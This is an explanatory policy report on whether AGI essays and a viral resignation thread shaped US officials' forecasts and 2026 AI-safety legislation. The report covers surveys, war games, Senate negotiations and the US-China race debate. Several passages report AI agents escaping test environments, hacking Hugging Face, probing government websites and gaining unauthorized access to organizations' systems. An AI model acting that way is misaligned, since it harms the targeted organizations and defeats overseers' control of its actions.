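RAND, which Jason Matheny went on to run after leaving the Biden White House, organizes AGI games on a much larger scale. Its center on the geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes a game in which players act as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council and advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Another game begins with the accidental release of a virus that AI helped to create. Its ten sessions drew 119 people,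 including senior government officials, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. An official who worries about rogue AI may have picked up the idea at RAND without ever seeing "AI 2027".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought whoever built AGI first would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. If real officials reason the same way, Aschenbrenner's claim about a decisive military lead could affect their advice as much as his predicted date for AGI.

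Some AI exercises have nothing to do with AGI. In July 2026 the think tank CSIS took members and staff of two House committees through a simulated Taiwan crisis to test how US officials might respond to cyberattacks that used AI, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Attending an AI war game therefore doesn't show that a staffer has heard the case for a short AGI timeline.

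### The forum in the Capitol

On September 18, 2025, about 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, companies and nonprofits met in the Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the Manhattan Project, organized the forum with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against dangerous AI. The institute also funded the forum, and a month later it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

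The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) names two members of Congress who took part, Foster and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Foster also attended the Center for AI Policy's exhibition, which suggests these events attract people who are already interested. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so the published account doesn't show which views came from officials.

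Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the federation, wrote three short papers for participants to read beforehand. The first explains AGI and describes two views of where AI is heading. One is that AGI could soon lead to superintelligence. The other is that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did. Stephenson points out that the first view calls for something like nuclear policy, while the second calls for regulating particular industries and helping workers adapt.

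Stephenson also pointed to the METR trend as evidence from outside the essays for fast progress. Samuel Hammond had cited the same trend to a House subcommittee the day before the forum. If the trend continued, Stephenson wrote, AI might handle month-long software tasks by 2030. That would take six or seven more doublings, at seven months each.

"Situational Awareness" appears once, in the second paper, on a list of five proposals for large national efforts. The one-sentence entry describes the essay as outlining a government-led project to develop AGI and superintelligence, starting within three years. The list also includes the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute that paid for the forum. None of the papers mention "AI 2027".

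This clear citation shows that the essay's title and one of its ideas circulated among people who advise the government. But a participant who relied on the paper would have learned nothing about Aschenbrenner's estimates of computing power, his fear of Chinese spies, or why he wanted the US to have a two-year lead. There is also no evidence that participants opened the essay afterward, or even read the paper.

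The paper mentioned only one of Aschenbrenner's ideas, and panelists were skeptical of it. They argued that the Manhattan Project had depended on secrecy and central control, while private companies around the world develop AI largely in the open. They also doubted that the United States and China were in the same race, because China was putting more effort into spreading AI through its existing industries.

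Participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive but broadly agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early. They favored "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking whether or not the essays' dates were right. The resulting options include independent government testing of AI, more war games, and a coordinating office modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The federation offered these for discussion and noted that individual participants did not necessarily endorse them.

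### Who answered the 2026 survey

The best evidence of what people in this field expect is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and the institute offered each respondent $150.

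Eighty-seven percent of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 17 percent in or for Congress. Only 9 percent, or about nine people, had worked in the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports. The published results don't separate serving officials from former ones.

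### What they expected

The survey defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like (superintelligent) systems as AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains. "Human-level" could mean as good as an ordinary person or an expert, so respondents may have had different systems in mind.

The median best guess for AGI-like systems was 2032. About 63 percent of respondents expected them by that year, and 80 percent by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said AI would never advance from AGI-like systems to superintelligence. Respondents also gave years for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance, but 17 of them put their dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their 50 percent date. The researchers kept these respondents' best guesses and dropped their other dates. The dates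 are best read as rough judgments by people who are not professional forecasters.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39 percent were skeptical. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The range may be wide partly because the question, as published, doesn't define what counts as operating outside human control. An AI agent that escapes from a test for a few hours is outside human control, and several such cases became public soon after the survey closed.

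Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. When asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for leadership in AI, 35 percent said less than 1 percent, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

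In the most quoted result, which compares these answers, 61 percent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Only 45 percent of the 56, or about 25 people, put the risk above that level. The foreword nevertheless refers to "a majority of respondents".

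Speakers at the launch made larger mistakes. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although respondents' median estimate of the chance was one in three. Another speaker said that 70 percent thought AI already made biological weapons easier to develop. Only 25 people answered that section, of whom 33 percent thought so and another 37 percent expected it within two or three years. The headline of DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026), about people losing control of AI, was more accurate than either speaker. If experts can misstate a survey at its own launch, officials who know an essay only from a briefing may also misunderstand it.

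In the written comments, several respondents called loss of control an underrated danger and complained that the government had no procedure for acting on a warning sign. A vocal minority rejected AGI as a basis for policy. Some of them suspected companies of manipulating the definition to attract investment.

One respondent wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". The phrase is an OpenAI slogan, so this person had probably picked up some of the AI companies' language, though not necessarily from an essay. Several others preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" that would make the government more dependent on a few companies.

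Although respondents expected AGI fairly soon, most did not want to hurry. When asked to weigh speed against safety, 32 percent leaned toward safety, 29 percent leaned toward speed, and 38 percent chose a balance. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous AI, the kind all these forecasts describe.

### Comparing the dates

The survey's median is five years later than the 2027 in the essays. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. It includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, so the two surveys overlapped.

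| Who | When | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI that beats top experts at basically all cognitive tasks | Median about 2030 |
| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
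| AI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's definition is the hardest to meet. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform strong professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The question also asked when more than half the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if it does. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40 percent chance by 2050.

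The different definitions probably explain much of the 18-year gap between the AI experts and the national security practitioners, but the exact share is unknown. Two of the security survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so a shared definition was possible and would have made the comparison far more useful.

The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, before the panel had finished answering, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

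Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a forecasting site's question about "weakly general" AI and a model from the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027". But according to the AI Futures Project (2026), its original model predicted when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. That could happen well before AI matched people in all domains. The agreement is therefore weaker than it looks, and part of the comparison is between officials and the group whose influence is in question.

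Kokotajlo also gave Congress a forecast in person. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he put the chance that AI companies will automate their own research, another separate milestone, by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Senators could hear this forecast without reading either of his scenarios.

### Why the survey doesn't show what changed minds

The survey shows that many people who work on AI and national security expect AGI by the early 2030s. It is much weaker evidence about officials in general. The institute found respondents through professional contacts and their recommendations, which the researchers acknowledge probably brought in too many people who already considered AI important. More than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. If all 111 respondents answered the question about dates, about 89 expected AGI by 2035, only a quarter of the people invited.

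The Future of Life Institute, which funded the Capitol forum, also supported the survey. The project's focus on catastrophe and loss of control matches the institute's concerns and may have affected who was willing to answer, though the institute's support is no reason to think respondents misreported their views.

The survey had no known question about what respondents had read and no earlier round, so nobody can tell whether a person who answered 2032 had expected that year all along or would have said 2050 before the essays appeared. The median suggests that most respondents had not simply copied the essays' date. But a reader of "AI 2027" could have made a large change, from 2050 to 2032, without accepting the year in its title.

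Respondents had many other reasons to expect AGI soon. Most used AI tools at least several times a week, and some presumably saw classified assessments. The survey opened soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking ability and was still running when the company released its next models in June. Several respondents wrote that in recent months they had come to expect AGI sooner. By then "Situational Awareness" was about two years old and "AI 2027" more than a year old, so the new models are a more likely cause of that change.

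Researchers could survey the same people again and ask which texts they had read and when. Even then, readers' forecasts might differ from non-readers' because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to read an essay about it. To avoid this problem, researchers could give a summary of "AI 2027" to a random half of a group of officials and compare the two halves' forecasts some months later.

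## The resignation thread that reached Congress in September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The thread was the most widely seen AI warning of 2026. Aides may need a summary of "Situational Awareness", but the thread is only about 350 words long and takes about two minutes to read. It has a short timeline, like Aschenbrenner's essay, but Coxon wanted AI companies to slow down, and he didn't mention China. Two days later, a trade publication reported that his resignation had largely motivated a Senate bill, although the senators had started working on it well before he resigned.

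### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. In the most quoted sentence, he said that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

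That sentence reports what other people believe, without giving a date for AGI, a probability, or the number of people who believe it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. That decade ends in 2036, so he confirmed Coxon's general point but not the date Coxon gave.

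Coxon also tried to explain why people who feared AI kept building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He hoped American companies would agree to pace their work, and wrote that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

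He gave an interview the next day for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in its value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a slowdown would presumably make that worth less. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so. This is a milder charge than the one in his thread.

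Journalists soon complained that he had offered no proof and no policy. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the researcher named no project to shut down, published no documents and suggested no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed nothing secret about either company.

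The critics were right about the proof but less fair about the policy. Pacing agreements and a temporary ban are both policies, though Coxon didn't say who would enforce a ban or how it would work abroad. He doesn't appear to have answered these critics directly. In the Axios interview, which came out before Forlini's article, he had said that recent hacking incidents at the AI companies made the danger evident. Others made more specific accusations. Late that month the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely. Executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

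### Three weeks in Washington

Axios counted more than 115 million views of the thread by September 9, and Forlini counted more than 150 million a day later. The thread was so short that its readership was close to its circulation, since even someone who saw only the first post had read about a tenth of it.

Congress was still on its summer break on September 9, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published a post urging lawmakers to pass national safety rules before they adjourned. He cited a new stage in AI's capabilities, including those of OpenAI's own models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, voiced concerns the same day about a bill other senators were negotiating, according to Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

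The bill came from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Her sources considered the bill the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, whereas Coxon had warned about a superintelligence that people don't understand.

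Other lawmakers wanted to go further. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Sanders was preparing to introduce the ban on superintelligence that he and Casar had proposed. According to Hajdari's *A gamble with our lives*, the ban would be permanent, other advanced AI development would stop until a new regulator had set safety rules, and violators could spend up to 20 years in prison.

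On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Thune told Kight (2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*) that Amodei had called him beforehand to discuss AI safety and the bill. Thune and Klobuchar talked about the bill that Saturday night. When the Senate returned on Monday, Thune told reporters that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him, but he wanted a "light touch".

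The draft was still changing. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were also discussing giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model's release, and stopping states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

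Trump called the fears a hoax in a post that same Monday. He complained that industry leaders were asking for regulation that would bankrupt them, so he was probably answering Amodei and Altman rather than Coxon. He added that China's president had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Republican leaders in Congress didn't want to rush either. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said on Tuesday that companies were free to slow down on their own, but that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

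The Senate talks had stopped by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee couldn't take up a bill until after the November election. Democrats wanted testing before a model's release to be mandatory, but the draft made it optional. Cantwell also wanted to let the Commerce Department write rules, which Thune feared would make the executive branch too strong. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month.

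The companies did more of what Coxon had asked than Congress did. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it had just disclosed that its AI agents had broken into or probed government websites, which explains these decisions more directly than a resignation at a competitor does. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

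### October to December

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek court orders against them. On October 20, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive after long being seen as the champion of safety.

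No major AI safety bill had become law by early December. At that point, Transformer counted three leading proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. That power is closer to Coxon's temporary ban than anything in the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft, though most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

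### Whether the thread produced the Senate bill

The claim that the thread prompted the bill comes from LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an article for an association of privacy professionals. LaCasse attributes the claim to the sources in Gold's report for Semafor, but Gold's report doesn't contain it. Gold wrote that the thread had jolted lawmakers and, in the next sentence, that the bill was already "in-the-works". LaCasse seems to have merged the two statements. According to the headline of LaCasse's article, cyberattacks are fueling Congress's focus on AI.

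Senate staff could hardly have started the bill from nothing on the evening of September 8, because AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft text by September 10. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) mentioned their earlier work together in June 2025. Cruz had reportedly been aiming for a committee session on AI bills on July 29, 2026, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

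Most of the competing proposals were older than the thread too.

| Proposal | Before September 8 | Main measure in September | Would slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Under negotiation | Companies must take reasonable precautions | Not directly |
| Sanders and Casar | Unveiled September 3 | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI | Yes |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Related draft released in June | Companies publish safety frameworks | Not directly |
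| Hawley and Blumenthal | Existing bill | Energy Department tests advanced AI | Not directly |
| Lieu and Moran | Existing bill | "Kill switch"; government can order shutdowns | Only in an emergency |
| Khanna's plan | None known | Certification, liability and a new agency | Possibly |

Sanders and Casar had the only proposal that clearly matched Coxon's request for restraint, and they unveiled it five days before Coxon resigned. The thread could still have affected how much attention these bills got. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the doomsday warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, which fits the dates much better than LaCasse's version. But Solender was referring to warnings from several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, not just Coxon's.

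### The summer's escapes as a rival cause

In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, and it disclosed a fourth incident the day after Coxon resigned. These incidents gave lawmakers specific events with a victim and a company to question, which Coxon did not.

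On September 10 Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack for a planned Senate investigation. Five days later he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. The passages Solender quotes from their letter don't mention the resignation. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents first and "multiple whistleblower accounts" second.

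The timing is better evidence that the thread prompted the political response. In July, after the escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their request was much the same as Coxon's and came from more senior people, but Lichtenberg found no political response to match the one in September. Within about 48 hours of the thread, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Khanna published his plan. Amodei's essay had not yet appeared and lawmakers were still away, so neither the essay nor their return to Washington can explain these reactions.

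After September 12 the causes are much harder to separate. Lawmakers returned from a five-week break to a summer's worth of incidents, a viral thread, and two chief executives calling for a slowdown. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that much of Washington's debate before that weekend had been about data centers and their electricity use. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to think that companies could now agree to slow down, so some of the thread's effect was an effect of the attack.

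Earlier resignations suggest that the audience had changed more than the argument. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centers, which grew sharply after February. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already distrusted the industry may have been more willing to believe one of its own researchers.

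Lichtenberg also suggests that the thread set off an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. If a senator heard about the danger that week from a reporter, a constituent and a celebrity, all three may have been relying on the same seven posts.

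## The charge that these texts turned AI into a race

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would make the US lose its edge over China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks arguments like this rest largely on a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the US-China story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who tell it benefit from it through investments or looser regulation. In his view, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

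Critics who extend this argument to the essays and scenarios can make a serious case. Aschenbrenner and others told American officials that China would race to build superintelligence, when its leaders had shown little sign of wanting to. Officials who believed this would deny China chips, cut safety rules and refuse to negotiate. Chinese leaders would then conclude that the US wanted permanent dominance and start racing in earnest. The forecast would come true because people had believed it, and the two governments would be too suspicious to talk despite their shared interest in avoiding disaster.

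The charge combines the claims that the texts describe a race that did not exist, that they create one when people believe them, and that they displace cooperation. Each could be true without the others. For example, talk of a race could ruin the chances of an agreement even if China had been racing all along.

### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998, arguing that the size of a danger doesn't settle whether people treat it as a matter of security. If pollution from a power plant near a border killed ten people a year in the country next door, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but many would expect a military response if a missile from across the border killed five. An issue becomes a matter of security only when someone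 with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something, such as a nation, and an audience accepts the claim.

In his 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers that could threaten everyone, including nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found two competing ways of talking about such dangers. Describing them as threats to humanity favors mutual restraint, while describing them as threats to the nation favors staying ahead of rivals. When the great powers chose the second, they usually failed to deal with the danger. In 1946 the US proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans had one, and both countries went on to build thousands. Governments did better with the ozone hole, and to some extent with biological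 weapons.

By July 2024, a month after *Situational Awareness* came out, critics were using Sears's work against it. Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Three of his seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to AGI's danger to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead over China so that American developers could slow down if their systems looked dangerous.

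The critics doubted that a government could use a lead to slow down once it saw AI as a matter of national survival. The US kept building the atomic bomb after the German program had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. A government that can't tell when it is ahead won't feel safe enough to slow down. This is a strong objection because Aschenbrenner's plan for safety depends on using the lead that way.

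They also argued that if AGI required a huge national effort, it would arrive much later unless someone first frightened governments into paying for it. That argument has held up poorly, because American companies found the money themselves. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (June 2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology there, cited estimates that these companies would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centers and computing the next year.

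Securitisation theory also holds that an attempt to securitise an issue fails if the audience doesn't accept it. Aschenbrenner tried to securitise superintelligence, but the US government mostly did not act as though he had succeeded. By late 2026 it had not started the project he predicted, and it had approved sales of powerful chips to China. The chip controls of October 2022 were an exceptional measure, but they came before his essay.

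### What China's leaders wanted

"AI 2027" predicted that China's leader would nationalize AI research in mid-2026 and start sending most new chips to one site. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported in spring 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state AGI program would need to do. In July, President Xi Jinping went to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and promoted open models that anyone can download, which is nearly the opposite of hoarding them in a secret national project.

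Chinese policy documents support the same conclusion. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a finish line. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of the government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough.

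Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but want it for factories, hospitals, schools and drug research. They see it much as they saw the internet. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. But Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and a government with a secret AGI program would be unlikely to announce it there.

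Chan, who has looked for signs of such a program, told Ross Douthat in May 2026 that it would need so much power and construction that the US would probably notice (*China's Not the Problem. We Are*, The New York Times). He also took Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that it was not sprinting toward AGI, though Chinese companies could still use such chips in data centers abroad.

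By contrast, CSET, the Georgetown center whose researchers helped design the chip controls, argues that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". It says China is pursuing AGI and practical uses at the same time, and is backing several approaches to AGI, including large language models, AI modeled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists think the embodied approach is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI. A factory robot can therefore be part of an AGI program, which makes Chan's distinction less clear than it first appears.

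Xi has also spoken in competitive terms. He told senior party leaders that China must achieve superiority in AI, according to a 2025 state media report that CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, agreed that "race" oversimplifies the relationship. But he thought the idea was more "baked into the dynamic" in China, while American politicians used it more to justify policies they already wanted.

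The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because China can fund AGI research for decades without believing that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage. The evidence contradicts the claim that China has no interest in AGI, but gives little support to the claim that it is racing the US for a decisive advantage.

American policy may also partly explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. The export controls may therefore have kept China out of the race that critics say the controls provoke. Chan guesses that Beijing would mostly do more of what it already does if it had the best chips, but nobody has been able to test this.

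The first claim fits other people's statements better than it fits the essays. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and in *AI 2027*, China changes course a year after the scenario's publication. Both forecast a race, although readers could easily think they were describing one already under way. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, by contrast, had said that China was already racing. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had already launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

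### How old the race talk is

Altman's pitch came seven years before "Situational Awareness". After China published its national AI plan in 2017, American defense contractors and think tanks soon compared the contest to the space race. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the same argument in the Senate in 2018, warning that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

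Ó hÉigeartaigh had already written about the problem in 2018, with the philosopher Stephen Cave. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), they distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. The talk can do harm by itself, because a company that believes it is racing may treat safety checks as obstacles, whether or not it has a serious rival. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* adds that, in practice, an AI race had "long since established itself". *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) described the US and China as already engaged in a dangerous race for military uses of AI, and Jake Sullivan's exercise that year simulated a race to AGI.

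Competition with China was the default view in Washington before any of these texts appeared, but the texts could still have changed what people thought the competition was about. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, policy circles took up the new ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner, whose main claims are the same, probably helped spread these ideas in 2024, but they were already popular.

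The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says this winner-takes-all view has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks in Washington. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society similarly says American strategy reflects a belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, although he accepts that the competition is real.

That described Biden's White House better than Trump's, which kept the word "race" but dropped most of what the essays had added to it. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Trump, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks wanted to win a race for customers, which a country can do without building AGI.

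Companies also had much more to gain from calling AI a race than essayists did. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's 2025 AI strategy, and used the rivalry to support requests for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Neither argument depends on a forecast of AGI. Transformer's history relies heavily on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. But anyone can check the company documents it cites.

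### Texts that report a race

Some defenders say these texts only described what was happening. This defense is strongest when applied to the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that the leading developers are trapped, because if Google quit tomorrow over the dangers of AI, the others would carry on. He thinks only governments can slow them all down, and that Washington and Beijing would both have to agree. Mark Beall had told Congress much the same when he distinguished competition with China from humanity's race against loss of control.

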